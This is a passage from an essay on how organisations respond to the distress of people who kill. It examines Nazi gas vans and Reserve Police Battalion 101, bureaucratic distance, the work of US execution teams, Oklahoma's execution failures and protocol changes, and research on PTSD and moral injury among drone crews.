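| Mid-September 1941 | Nebe and a police chemist try explosives and then engine exhaust on psychiatric patients in Minsk and Mogilev |
| Early October | The SS security office in Berlin starts work on gas vans |
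| Early November | SS officers and chemists test a van on about 30 prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp |
| Late November and December | Killing units begin to use the vans in Ukraine and at Chełmno, in occupied Poland |

The surviving documents on the vans begin only in 1942, so Beer had to rebuild this sequence largely from post-war testimony. Several witnesses said the motive was the effect of shooting on the men who did it. The head of the workshop that converted the vans said his superior had told him the execution squads were close to nervous breakdown. Jeckeln testified in 1945 that Himmler had called shooting too complicated and a bad influence on the men.

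### Other reasons for using gas

The regime had been gassing psychiatric patients since January 1940 in what it called its "euthanasia" programme, so the shooters' distress can't explain where the idea of using gas came from. In 1940, a mobile unit under Herbert Lange killed 1,588 patients at Soldau in less than three weeks. When the programme officially stopped in August 1941, the SS could draw on its methods and some of its staff.

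Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, gave two reasons for using gas in a passage that Lifton cites: shooting could not have killed the expected number of victims, and it would have placed too heavy a burden on the SS men. Secrecy was another motive. Becker (1942), in *Difficulties with the Gas-Vans*, a letter to Berlin from the chemist who inspected the vans, reported that he had disguised some as house trailers but that civilians still called them "death vans". He also warned that unloading the bodies was doing the crews enormous psychological damage, so the new method had created a new source of the distress it was supposed to remove.

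Some officials' revulsion at the shootings depended on who the victims were. Wilhelm Kube, who governed the Minsk region, described the local Jews as "animalistic hordes" but objected to shooting Jews from Germany, who he said came from "our cultural milieu". According to Russell, Kube argued with his superiors for a more humane way of killing the German Jews, but Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, overruled him.

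Gas never replaced shooting in most of the territory where the shooters had become distressed. An expert report published by HDOT, a website about a libel trial over Holocaust denial, describes shooting as the most common method of killing Jews in most of the land that Germany occupied after June 1941. The Germans used the gas chambers mainly to kill Jews from central and western Poland and people they deported there. The gas vans broke down so often that, according to the Jewish Museum in Prague's *Mobile gas chambers (Gaswagen)*, their crews often used them to drive prisoners to a firing squad. Even so, Beer cites an internal note from June 1942 that put the number of people killed in three vans since December at 97,000.

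So the men's distress was one of several reasons for the move to gas, and probably a stronger one for the vans than for the camps. How much it contributed doesn't much affect the test of the feedback hypothesis. Himmler learned that shooting people harmed the shooters, and he acted on it. He could have taken their distress as evidence that the killing was wrong only if he had been willing to consider whether it was. In Argyris and Schön's terms, this was very effective single-loop learning, in which the SS changed its methods while its aim grew.

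### Reserve Police Battalion 101 at Józefów

The commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101 told his men they could decline to take part in a mass shooting, a choice few killers are known to have had. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the events from judicial records, including interrogations of 210 former members. The rank and file were mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, many of them dock workers, truck drivers or salesmen. In July 1942 they received orders to round up the 1,800 Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everybody else.

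Major Wilhelm Trapp explained this to them at dawn on 13 July, with tears in his eyes. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to hold his tongue, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward. A lieutenant had arranged a different assignment for himself the day before.

More men dropped out once the shooting began. Some asked their sergeant for other work, some loitered by the trucks trying to look busy, and some deliberately fired past their victims. One reached his fourth victim, missed, ran into the forest and vomited. *Ordinary Men*, Browning's book on the battalion, estimates that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. The rest carried on until about 1,500 people were dead. Trapp spent the day in the village, weeping and complaining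 about his orders, and no witness remembered seeing him at the shooting.

Those who withdrew caused the battalion very little trouble. Several pleaded weakness or bad nerves, an excuse Trapp had invited by asking who was not up to the task, and one that did not challenge the killing itself. The lieutenant was more direct. He told Trapp that he would take no part in future actions without an explicit order, and he wrote to Hamburg asking to be recalled. Trapp protected him and passed orders against Jews to the lieutenant's deputy instead, so the lieutenant could stay out of the killings while they continued. That November he went home to a post with Hamburg's police president, and he was later promoted.

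After Józefów the battalion usually worked with auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited in prisoner-of-war camps and trained at Trawniki. These men drove people from their homes, shot those who could not walk and packed the trains to the Treblinka extermination camp, while the policemen mostly stood guard. Decades later the policemen still described Józefów with horror, but they spoke of the deportations with detachment, typically saying "I was only in the police cordon there."

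The division of labour explains only part of this. The same battalion also searched the forests for Jews in hiding and shot them on the spot, at ranges as close as at Józefów. Browning found that later actions were much easier for men who had shot all day at Józefów, and he thinks that the first massacre and heavy drinking had numbed them. Habit can evidently have some of the same effect as distance, and much of the men's distress might have faded within a few months even if their commander had ignored it.

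### Goldhagen's reading and Browning's reply

Browning's account assumes that many of the men were reluctant to begin with, which the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen disputes. In the symposium published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), Goldhagen argued that a murderous antisemitism had become common sense in Germany and that ordinary Germans killed Jews because they believed it was right. He pointed out that so many policemen volunteered that some had to stay behind, that they ordered photographs of killings as mementos, and that they committed cruelties nobody had commanded. If he is right, the men's distress was mostly squeamishness about blood, and few of them had moral objections for the SS to ignore.

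Browning replied to Goldhagen by citing Oswald Rufeisen, a witness with no reason to flatter the police. Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. By his account, three of the 13 Germans there never joined expeditions against Jews, and nobody bothered them about it. He also said the men seemed to regard these killings as "dirty" and preferred not to discuss them. Browning also cited 14 young Luxembourgers in Battalion 101, who had not grown up with German antisemitism and apparently killed like the others. This argument is weaker, because it rests on one German witness and on what the Luxembourgers left out of their memoirs. Browning's more damaging criticism is that Goldhagen excluded uncorroborated testimony in which perpetrators excused themselves, which removes much of the possible evidence of reluctance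 before the analysis begins.

Browning's view that the killers were not all alike is the more convincing one. But a man can feel sick at killing and still approve of it, so the shooters' breakdowns are not in themselves evidence of conscience.

The two largely agree that a German could decline to shoot Jews without serious punishment. Browning adds that the authorities court-martialled men who encouraged others not to shoot. A policeman could therefore withdraw from a massacre as long as he kept his reasons to himself. Letting unwilling men withdraw did not protect the victims, because the willing men carried on shooting.

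### Killing from an office

The men at Józefów could not avoid knowing what they had done, but other participants worked at desks. Historian Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) describes a vast administrative process in which ordinary officials defined, registered, dispossessed and transported the victims. His later research showed that railway staff handled deportation trains much like other passenger traffic, with timetables, group fares and reduced rates for children. A clerk could calculate these fares without hating the passengers or seeing them arrive.

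Hannah Arendt thought she saw this kind of person on trial in Jerusalem in 1961. Adolf Eichmann had organized deportations from an office in Berlin, and in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she portrayed him as a careerist who spoke in clichés and seemed unable to think from anyone else's point of view. In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued more broadly that moral responsibility arises from nearness to other people, and that modern organizations suppress it by putting many steps between an act and its result and by teaching staff to judge their work on technical grounds.

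In a 1973 article, *Violence without Moral Restraint*, the psychologist Herbert Kelman had divided the process into authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Authorization works much like Bandura's displacement of responsibility, and dehumanization is also on Bandura's list. Kelman's useful addition is routinization, which breaks the work into steps that leave little occasion to ask moral questions. Even someone who has no need to excuse himself might therefore never form an objection.

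Historians have objected that many administrators were neither thoughtless nor ill informed. In *Hitler's Bureaucrats*, Yaacov Lozowick argued that Eichmann and his colleagues were committed antisemites who understood what they were doing. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* draws on conversations that Eichmann recorded in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he boasted of his work and regretted that it had not gone further. He had also seen some of the killing. He told his Israeli interrogators that he had watched a gassing at Chełmno and a shooting at Minsk and had found them horrible, but he continued to arrange the trains afterwards. Arendt may still be right about some of the railway clerks, but Eichmann, her main example, is a bad example of what she described.

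Even camp staff could avoid seeing the killing. Russell recounts that Franz Stangl, the commandant of Treblinka, avoided the barracks where victims undressed because he could not bear to talk to people who were about to die. After the war, nothing made him more indignant than the accusation that he had personally fired into a crowd. Oskar Gröning, a bookkeeper at Auschwitz, took comfort in working away from the gas chambers. Bauman's theory describes distance as something organizations impose on their staff, but Stangl and Gröning, who both knew what was happening, also maintained some of it for themselves.

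Bureaucracy doesn't always put physical distance between killers and victims. Russell describes Babi Yar as a thoroughly bureaucratic operation, with desks, written rules and specialized jobs, but its marksmen stood over the people they shot.

### Limits of the comparison with present-day forces

Himmler's units differed from most present-day armed forces above all in their aim. Their task was to kill civilians, so they reported such killings as successes. An army that accepts the law of war has at least declared that it does not want such deaths, and a soldier who reports them can appeal to his commanders' own rules. In many countries he also has a legal duty to refuse a plainly criminal order. Critics who liken killing by autonomous weapons to the systematic killing of the Holocaust have to allow for this difference in purpose.

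Nazi Germany also had no free press or independent parliament that could take up a policeman's complaint. It beheaded students of the White Rose, a resistance group, for distributing leaflets that condemned the regime's mass murders. Military defeat ended the killing. Poland executed Trapp after the war, but German prosecutors did not investigate the battalion as a whole until 1962. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, 14 of its members went on trial in 1967 and only five received prison terms, which appeals later reduced.

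A lawful government can repeat one part of this history by treating the distress of those who kill as a problem of staffing and health. A commander today who rotates exhausted crews, or spares them the sight of the dead, may be thinking only of their welfare, but he should still expect to hear less from them about what his strikes have done.

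## American execution teams and the division of their work

American prisons that carry out death sentences have long tried to spare their staff the feeling of having killed someone. They divide the work into small tasks and often hide who performed the last one. These methods depend little on physical distance, since the staff are in the same building as the prisoner and some of them have to hold him down.

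### How prisons divide and hide the killing

Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes strap-down teams in which each officer secures one part of the body: the left leg, the right leg, the left arm and torso, the right arm and torso, or the head. A guard at San Quentin in California, who had strapped down prisoners' legs for 126 executions, said, "I wasn't the executioner."

Other arrangements create doubt about who caused the death. In Utah's firing squads, one of the five rifles has traditionally held a blank, and the shooters do not know which. German commanders in 1941 had several men fire at each victim for much the same reason. In the late 1980s Fred Leuchter, a designer of execution equipment, sold Missouri and other states a lethal injection machine with two operators. Both pressed a button, and the machine determined which button released the drugs without recording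 which it was. A Utah shooter knows he had a four-in-five chance of firing a live round, and an operator of Leuchter's machine knew he had a one-in-two chance of releasing the drugs, but each knows that he took part.

The walls that hide executioners can also keep them from seeing the prisoner. In Texas the warden stood at the prisoner's head and signalled to an anonymous executioner in the next room, as Sara Rimer reported in the *New York Times* in 2000. The Nation's *Killing Time* places the executioner behind a two-way mirror, through which he could look in. Oklahoma's three volunteer executioners had no view of the prisoner. According to Aspinwall and Branstetter (2014), in *Clayton Lockett left Stephanie Neiman in a ditch off a dirt road*, they worked in a cramped side room, sometimes by flashlight, and signalled to the people next door by pushing coloured pencils through holes in the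 wall, with red meaning that there might be a problem.

Even people standing beside the prisoner may be unable to tell what is happening to him. Many states have used three drugs in turn: a sedative or anaesthetic, a paralysing agent, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. Human Rights Watch's *So Long as They Die* argues that the paralysing drug's only apparent purpose is to keep the prisoner still so that staff and witnesses don't see convulsions. Human Rights Watch opposes the death penalty, but Oklahoma's lawyers conceded in 2010 that potassium chloride would be painful without an anaesthetic. If the first drug fails, the prisoner may be in agony but look asleep, so nobody in the room will know to report it.

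In Oklahoma, then, the officers who touched the prisoner did not kill him, and the executioners who killed him did not see him.

### The 2005 study of execution staff

Michael Osofsky began interviewing prison guards in Louisiana in the 1990s, while still in high school. His father, a psychiatrist who worked there, helped him, and so did Burl Cain, the warden of the state penitentiary at Angola. By 2003 Osofsky had conducted 246 interviews, according to *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación.

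In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) tested whether moral disengagement helps prison staff to carry out executions. They compared three groups at penitentiaries in three Southern states: execution teams, support teams who comforted the prisoner and the victims' families, and guards who had no part in executions. They assessed Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement with a questionnaire that asked how far each person agreed with 19 statements. These included the claims that the Bible teaches that murders must be avenged, that executions today minimize suffering, and that murderers have forfeited the right to live.

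The execution teams gave the strongest moral, social and economic justifications, were the most likely to disown personal responsibility, and dehumanized the prisoners most. The support teams rejected this kind of reasoning more firmly than the uninvolved guards did.

The study found that the support teams disengaged less than the uninvolved guards, even though they were much closer to executions. La Nación's summary, that disengagement rises the closer people are to an execution, is therefore not quite accurate. The execution teams differed from both groups in that they took part in the killing. This fits Bandura's theory better than a simple effect of closeness would, since guards who have killed nobody have no killing to excuse.

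Support staff who had taken part in more executions reasoned more like the execution teams. Bandura attributes this to their hearing victims' families describe the murders. Members of the execution teams also said that the work got easier with practice, and some found this disturbing. One said that the first execution had really affected him but the next two or three had not, adding, "It affected me that it didn't affect me." He evidently stayed in the job after noticing this change.

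The study has serious limits. It relied on what staff said about themselves at one point in time, so it can't show whether the work changed people's beliefs or attracted people who already held them. The apparent change in support staff may reflect who stayed, because those who were most upset may have left after an execution or two. The questionnaire also can't easily distinguish an excuse from a sincere belief, since many voters who have no part in executions think that murderers forfeit the right to live.

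Osofsky also needed the prison managers' cooperation. According to PsychiatryOnline, only two people refused to take part in an earlier round of 50 interviews, and the warden was among those he interviewed. People may have agreed because they trusted Osofsky, or because they were reluctant to turn down a project that the warden supported.

### Staff who suffered or changed their minds

Journalists who approached execution workers directly rather than through their managers heard about much more distress. NPR's *Carrying out executions took a secret toll on workers* (2022) draws on interviews with 26 people who had between them worked on more than 200 executions in 17 states and the federal death chamber. Most described serious mental or physical effects, and only one had received psychological support from the government. A few had volunteered and said the work did not bother them much. None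 of those whose jobs had required them to witness executions in 13 of those states expressed support for the death penalty afterwards.

Craig Baxley executed ten people in South Carolina. At least two executioners were supposed to share the injections, but staff shortages often left him to do them alone, so he had no doubt that he had caused the deaths. The death certificates recorded "state-assisted homicide", he told NPR, "and the state was me." He thought about suicide until recently. Ron McAndrew, a Florida warden, was in charge in 1997 when flames rose from Pedro Medina's head in the electric chair. The electrician looked to him for instructions, and McAndrew let the execution continue. He said the stress of witnessing eight executions drove him to drink a bottle of scotch a day.

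Some people who never entered the chamber were just as badly affected. Laura Briggs, a law clerk, had to watch for last-minute court filings that might stop a federal execution, and she barely ate or slept for fear of missing one. She did not see the prisoner die, but she was acutely aware of her own part in whether he lived. She had held no strong opinion on capital punishment before, but afterwards she firmly opposed it.

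Some of these changes of mind came from concern for the staff. Frank Thompson, who supervised Oregon's first two executions in more than 30 years, turned against the death penalty after seeing what the preparations did to his staff. His objection was moral, but a prison system could address much of it with counselling and longer breaks.

The people who talk to reporters about executions are unlikely to be typical of execution staff. NPR's interviewees included a defence lawyer and a minister who prayed with a condemned man, and former staff may be freer to speak than current staff. Don Cabana, who oversaw six executions in Mississippi and spent the rest of his life campaigning for abolition, appears in the Equal Justice Initiative's *The Death Penalty and Regret*, but a warden who retired contentedly would have no reason to appear there. Some of the staff whom NPR's reporter profiled in an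 earlier investigation of executions in South Carolina still supported the death penalty, according to Nieman Storyboard's *Reporting the untold tales of executioners’ songs*.

Osofsky's sample probably had the opposite bias, towards people who could tolerate the work. Both sets of interviews may be accurate. An officer with another execution next month has good reason to believe in the work, and he may think differently 20 years later. Finding out whether officers' views change would require following the same people for decades. *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars* (Chiappetta and Johnson, 2021), a study of trauma in execution teams, relied mainly on three existing publications.

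Staff who object while still in the job can face retaliation. Penal Reform International reports that one guard got "weird duty, weird hours" after asking to leave an execution team, and that others heard threats of worse-paid work. Many staff say nothing. Catarino Escobar, a Nevada officer, played the prisoner in a rehearsal and became convinced that he was really about to die. He has never told his family what he did in the chamber. A prison nurse in South Carolina became withdrawn after his first execution but kept doing the job so that a colleague would not have to.

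In 2024, 72 corrections officers openly asked Missouri's governor to spare Brian Dorsey, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Hidden Casualties*. They said that they believed in law and order but that death was not the right punishment for him. Neither a wall nor the division of labour kept their objection from reaching the one official who could act on it, but the governor refused, and the state executed Dorsey at a prison 15 miles from death row.

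### Oklahoma after the Lockett execution

On 29 April 2014 Oklahoma executed Clayton Lockett, who had shot a young woman and had his accomplices bury her while she was still breathing. Public Radio Tulsa's *State Releases Summary of Lockett Execution Investigation* (2014) describes how a paramedic and a doctor spent 51 minutes trying to find a usable vein before settling on one in his groin. The warden then covered him with a sheet to preserve his dignity, so she could not watch the intravenous line as she normally would. The drugs leaked into the surrounding tissue and caused a swelling larger than a golf ball.

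After the doctor declared him unconscious, Lockett began to writhe, groan and strain against the gurney. Officials lowered the blinds in front of the witnesses. Robert Patton, the director of the corrections department, was on a telephone outside the chamber. He learned that there were no more drugs and called off the execution, but Lockett died ten minutes later. The process took 43 minutes.

Journalists had watched part of it, and Governor Mary Fallin ordered the state's Department of Public Safety to investigate. It was not a very independent body, since its general counsel had defended Oklahoma's lethal injections in court in 2010. Its investigators did interview more than 100 people, and they made 11 recommendations. Brewer, in *Outline of Okla.'s changes to execution protocol*, sets these beside the old and new rules. The main changes were as follows:

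| Problem in April 2014 | New rule |
|---|---|
| A sheet hid the intravenous line | Members of the medical team watch the line throughout |
| The search for a vein had no time limit | After an hour the director consults the governor's office about a postponement |
| The prison had no spare drugs | Staff keep an extra set |
| The director was outside on a telephone | The director stands inside the chamber |
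| The executioners had no formal training | They train at least weekly for 35 days beforehand |
| Staff did not know what to do when the line failed | Anyone who notices a departure from procedure tells the team leader, who tells the director |

All 11 recommendations concerned the conduct, recording or timing of executions, not whether the state should carry them out. But the new rules reduced moral distance in one respect, by putting the director where he could see the prisoner. Oklahoma made this change because it had found that people make mistakes when they cannot see what they are doing.

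Oklahoma could have learned this earlier. In 2001 Loyd LaFevers convulsed repeatedly as he died, and an investigator for the state medical examiner recorded that his intravenous line had leaked after the first drug. Yet in 2014 the public safety commissioner said of the old procedure, "For almost 25 years, 110 consecutive times, it worked" (News On 6, 2014), which was true in the sense that all the prisoners died.

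The revised procedure failed the first time it was used, in January 2015, when the state executed Charles Warner with the wrong drug, potassium acetate instead of potassium chloride. The Multicounty Grand Jury of Oklahoma's *Interim Report Number 14* (2016) explains how so many people missed the error. The new protocol divided the staff into nine teams and made nobody responsible for checking the drugs. A pharmacist working from a telephone order bought the wrong drug, and an agent carried it to the prison in an unmarked, sealed box. The custody form left out the names of the drugs, supposedly to protect the pharmacist's identity. The warden copied "potassium acetate" from the labels onto one form and, after the execution, wrote "potassium chloride" on another. The official who reviewed the execution was not allowed to know who had taken part, so he couldn't check their qualifications.

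The warden told the grand jury that he had assumed others had checked the drugs. "There are just some things you ask questions about," he said, and some things you don't. Psychologists usually discuss how diffusion of responsibility eases the conscience, but in this case it also hid an error that anyone could have caught by reading a label. The secrecy that protected the staff made the error harder to find.

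The error came to light in September 2015, as the same prison prepared to execute Richard Glossip. The doctor who led the medical team had missed the label in January, but this time he noticed it and told others, the only member of the execution teams to do so. The governor's general counsel wanted to go ahead with potassium acetate anyway and argued against telling the public that the state might have used it on Warner. But Glossip received a stay, partly because the doctor had objected to the drug, though not to the killing itself.

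The grand jury proposed checks at every step, a review by outsiders, and an independent ombudsman at each execution to whom staff could take concerns anonymously. It wanted senior officials to "foster an atmosphere conducive to speaking up", which it knew would be hard for people used to following orders. It also suggested that someone other than the warden deal with the prisoner in his last 35 days, because it was unfair to both if the warden then helped to execute him. That proposal would increase moral distance, because the official who had come to know the prisoner would not take part in his execution.

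Lincoln Daily News' *Oklahoma bungled drugs used in* reports that the warden, the corrections director and the governor's counsel all stepped down soon after testifying. Oklahoma carried out no executions for more than six years, then resumed them under a protocol that included the grand jury's proposals, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Updated protocol includes recommendations by 2016 multicounty grand jury*. The state had revised its execution method twice while still aiming to carry out executions.

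### The dispute over spacing executions

In 2022 the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals approved a schedule of 25 executions in 29 months. By the following January some of the prison staff were in distress and had said so privately to mental health experts visiting the prison for the condemned men's lawyers, according to a letter described in Oklahoma City Free Press' *‘Relentless Pace’ of Okla executions traumatized corrections staff*. The letter, whose signers included two former corrections directors and a former warden, asked Attorney General Gentner Drummond to seek a slower schedule. The staff's distress had reached him through the prisoners' defence and retired officials, even though the 2014 protocol had promised staff a meeting after every execution to raise concerns.

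JURIST's *Oklahoma AG requests more time between upcoming executions* (2023) reports that Drummond had also talked to staff after attending an execution on 12 January 2023. Five days after the execution, he asked the court to space executions 60 days apart instead of 30, and it agreed.

A year later the state asked for 90 days. Staff barely had time to rest after one execution before rehearsing the next, within earshot of offices, visiting rooms and prisoners' cells. At a hearing in March 2024, covered by The Frontier, an Oklahoma news site, Judge Gary Lumpkin said that staff needed to "suck it up" and dismissed the "sympathy stuff". Drummond replied that he looked the people who gave the injections in the eye afterwards and sympathized with them. He also warned that a tired team might botch another execution.

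The court's ruling that May was ambiguous. The Frontier's *Oklahoma court changes how executions are scheduled* reports that the judges declined to fix a 90-day interval but agreed to set dates one at a time, and that Drummond's office expected them to allow 90 days where possible. Lumpkin objected that the state had managed a faster pace in 2001–03, that soldiers face life-and-death situations without such allowances, and that victims' families had waited long enough. The families' wait is a serious concern, but the comparison with 2001–03 is weaker because it depends on the earlier staff having been unharmed, and execution workers seldom tell anyone when they have been harmed.

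Staff distress led to a change in this case, but only in the schedule. When the state asked for longer intervals between executions, it also asked the court to set dates for six more men. The longer intervals might help the executions continue by making the work bearable.

### People who decide but do not carry out the sentence

An execution officer whom Bandura quotes said it was for judges and juries, not him, to say yea or nay. Drawing on research by the psychologist Craig Haney, Bandura explains that jurors, too, tend to see their verdict as compelled by the judge's instructions, expect appeal judges to make the real decision, and doubt that the execution will ever happen. Governor Fallin's spokesman said in 2014 that "the courts schedule executions", while Lumpkin wrote that the state must follow the law its legislature had passed. Each participant could point to another as responsible,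 which seems to parallel the laboratory finding that people who give orders also lose some of their sense of agency.

The courts also remove some potential objectors at the start by excluding from capital juries anyone who unalterably opposes the death penalty. A retiring warden told Rimer that there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to decide who would start the injection. No state has tried this, but some officials closely involved in executions have sought to slow or stop them, which hints at how jurors might react. Drummond attends every execution in Oklahoma, and he asked for more time between them. In Oregon, Governor John Kitzhaber had to give Thompson his approval directly before each of the state's two executions, in 1996 and 1997. In 2011 he announced that there would be no more while he was in office. Remorse over his own part was not his only reason, since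 he also called the system compromised and inequitable. Unlike the prison staff, he had the authority to change the policy.

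## Drone crews who watch the people they kill

The crew of an armed drone may be thousands of miles from its victims, but it can watch them for weeks before killing them and for hours afterwards. Oklahoma's executioners, by contrast, worked a few feet from a prisoner they could not see. If seeing the victim moves people to object, drone crews should have had many objections. Researchers know a fair amount about how the work affects the crews' health, but much less about what the armed forces did with the crews' observations.

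### What a crew sees

A pilot and a sensor operator fly the Predator or its larger successor, the Reaper. The pilot controls the aircraft and releases the weapon, while the sensor operator works the camera and holds a laser on the target until the missile arrives. Sixta Rinehart (2026), in *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, notes that many sensor operators join straight from high school, some at 17. A mission intelligence coordinator supports the pilot and sensor operator, and analysts and commanders elsewhere can watch the same video.

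Before a planned killing, a crew may follow one man for days, weeks or months to learn his routine. Lee, in *The Distance Paradox*, quotes a Royal Air Force (RAF) pilot whose crew came to know when a man ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children. The missile takes perhaps half a minute to arrive. In July 2016 Lee sat behind a sensor operator who was guiding a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath until it struck, then exclaimed, "My heart's beating out of my chest!"

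A Reaper can stay after a strike to see what happens next, which a fast jet often can't do. The RAF pilot had watched people bring a man's body to his wife and children. Sixta Rinehart explains that crews also have to go back over the site to confirm the result, using a camera that can make it look about ten feet away, so they see the carnage twice.

Lee calls this combination of physical distance and visual closeness the "distance paradox". He estimates that at full magnification a Reaper crew sees its target about as well as a First World War pilot did from 100 yards. *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* takes up the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's argument that long surveillance gives operators knowledge of their opponent that confirms his humanity. This conflicts with a well-known scale by Dave Grossman, a writer on the psychology of killing, on which killing gets easier as the victim gets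 further away. A later author added drones at the far end of the scale, as the easiest way to kill. *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* replies that distance made killing easier for Grossman's bomber crews only because they could not see the people below.

Seeing a target clearly doesn't guarantee sympathy, as one of Lee's own examples shows. James McCudden, a British ace of the First World War, regretted shooting down a German aircraft from 100 yards without its crew seeing him. A few days later he wrote that another crew "deserved to die" because they had no idea how to defend themselves. Drone crews have used dehumanizing slang, including "squirter" for a person running from an explosion. They sometimes have weeks to get to know a target, but when they are protecting troops under fire, they may see the enemy only briefly, and the danger to the troops makes the killing easier to justify.

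### Rates of post-traumatic stress

Most studies have found low rates of PTSD among drone crews, lower than would be expected if watching death on a screen were as damaging as fighting on the ground. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, repeated an earlier survey of US Air Force operators. Wallace and Costello, in *Eye in the sky*, review other American studies, including Otto and Webber's on pilots and Prince and colleagues' on intelligence staff. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* covers British crews, and Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, used army records.

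| Group | Type of data | PTSD finding | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 US Air Force drone operators, 2010 | Anonymous questionnaire | 5% at high risk | 2% of non-combatant airmen |
| 1,094 US Air Force drone operators, 2012 | Anonymous questionnaire | 1.6% with high symptoms | 12–17% of soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan |
| 1,084 US Air Force drone operators | Questionnaire with a lower cut-off | 4.3% with significant symptoms | 10–18% of returning military personnel |
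| US Air Force drone pilots, 2003–2011 | Medical records | 0.9 diagnoses per 1,000 | 0.7 per 1,000 for pilots of crewed aircraft |
| US Air Force intelligence staff who watch live combat imagery | Anonymous questionnaire | 2.5% with symptoms | 2% of other staff in the same units |
| British drone operators | Questionnaires | No probable cases | No increased risk of mental health problems compared with other UK military groups |
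| 2,856 US Army drone operators, 2012–2014 | Medical and personnel records | 3.3% diagnosed | 6.9% of other enlisted soldiers |

The figures of 1.6% and 4.3% come from the same research team and the same checklist, which is scored from 17 to 85. The 1.6% figure counts people who scored at least 50, the usual threshold for PTSD. Wallace and Costello point out that the 4.3% figure also includes people who scored from 37 to 49. They defend including them because people with partial symptoms may develop the full disorder later, but 4.3% is still not the share of operators who had PTSD.

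Medical records give lower rates than anonymous surveys partly because they include only people whom a doctor has diagnosed. Wallace and Costello cite research in which military personnel were two to four times more likely to report symptoms anonymously than in a screening that identified them. Aircrew have a particular reason not to report symptoms, because a doctor can ground them. Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, said that taking a common type of antidepressant puts an operator on non-flying status. He was speaking in *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, an interview with SOAA, an association that campaigns for special operations personnel.

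Otto and Webber's comparison also rests on very few cases, since only three drone pilots and 20 pilots of crewed aircraft had a PTSD diagnosis. When they counted all mental health problems, including marital difficulties that needed counselling, 8.2% of drone pilots and 6% of the others had at least one. That difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

Anonymous surveys have a different weakness. About half of the operators did not respond in 2012, and those who had already left because of the work could not. The share of operators with high PTSD symptoms fell from 5% to 1.6% between the two Air Force surveys, after the service had improved access to psychologists. But the researchers had also switched from paper forms handed out at group meetings to a website, so some of the improvement may not be real.

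The army study is much larger and harder to interpret. Nelson and colleagues followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers and adjusted for factors including age, aptitude scores and time since combat. At any given time, a drone operator was 34% less likely than another soldier to receive a PTSD diagnosis. Operators were also 35% less likely to undergo screening, and those who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the army may select resilient people for the job, that operators may hide symptoms to keep working, or that repeated exposure through a screen may dull its effect. Only the last explanation would support the claim that distance numbs, and the records can't show which explanations are correct. Army operators also do a lot of reconnaissance, so many may never have fired a missile.

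Crews complained most about their working conditions. In 2012 the main sources of stress were short staffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours, and no operator named surveillance or weapon strikes as a top stressor. About 11% reported high distress, and people working more than 50 hours a week were roughly twice as likely to report it. The British survey found no cases of probable PTSD, but 70% of respondents said that psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning, and 41% reported potentially hazardous drinking. Their most common complaints were also about shifts.

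An early Air Force survey found more exhaustion and cynicism among crews of unarmed surveillance drones than among crews of armed ones. This is some evidence that killing is not the main cause of these crews' distress. Operators may have listed the problems they thought commanders could fix, especially since the 2012 invitation came from their commanders and promised that the results would help leaders understand their stress. Even so, a good shift schedule would probably have helped many of them more than a different kind of mission.

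### Moral injury among crews

Low rates of PTSD don't rule out moral injury, because an operator could have few PTSD symptoms and be deeply ashamed of what he has done. *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* points out that a crew in Nevada has little reason to fear for its life but can still feel guilty about killing. PTSD doesn't always require personal danger, though, because diagnostic rules now also recognize trauma from disturbing material that people see through their work.

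The article gives three reasons to expect moral injury in drone crews. They kill without accepting the risk to themselves that soldiers have traditionally believed gives them the right to kill. They go home after each shift to a life in which killing is forbidden. They also see their victims doing ordinary things. These philosophical arguments support taking the danger of moral injury seriously, but they do not measure how common the injury is.

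Lee's interviews give a better idea of how crews react. Between July 2016 and February 2018 he conducted 90 interviews with members of the RAF's Reaper community and observed both of its squadrons. Two interviewees had reached a point where they could no longer kill, even when the target was a confirmed enemy fighter and the strike was lawful. One, whom Lee calls Jake, had two men in view and could hit only one. He asked himself what right he had to decide which would live another sixty years. Most people were somewhere between these two and a very experienced crew member who described himself as "absolutely cold" during a strike.

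Jamie, a mission intelligence coordinator, had served on the ground in Afghanistan and joined the Reaper force to protect troops there. His first strike hit a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives but also killed several civilians. He and his crew watched for hours afterwards and saw people remove the bodies. Jamie's distress was about a strike that had gone wrong, while Jake's, like the Marine sniper's at Fallujah, was about one that the rules allowed.

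Much of the crews' distress was unrelated to their own strikes. Eighteen hours after returning from a school camping trip, one sensor operator watched a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it. Yackley said that what he saw people on the ground do to one another stayed with him more than the aftermath of a missile. Another of Lee's interviewees, Ross, found it hardest when his crew could not fire, perhaps because civilians were nearby, and had to leave a dangerous person free to kill.

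This is a problem for the feedback hypothesis, because a commander who responded to Ross's distress would fire more readily. A squadron leader who knew only that his crews were upset could not tell whether they were troubled by killing too many people or too few.

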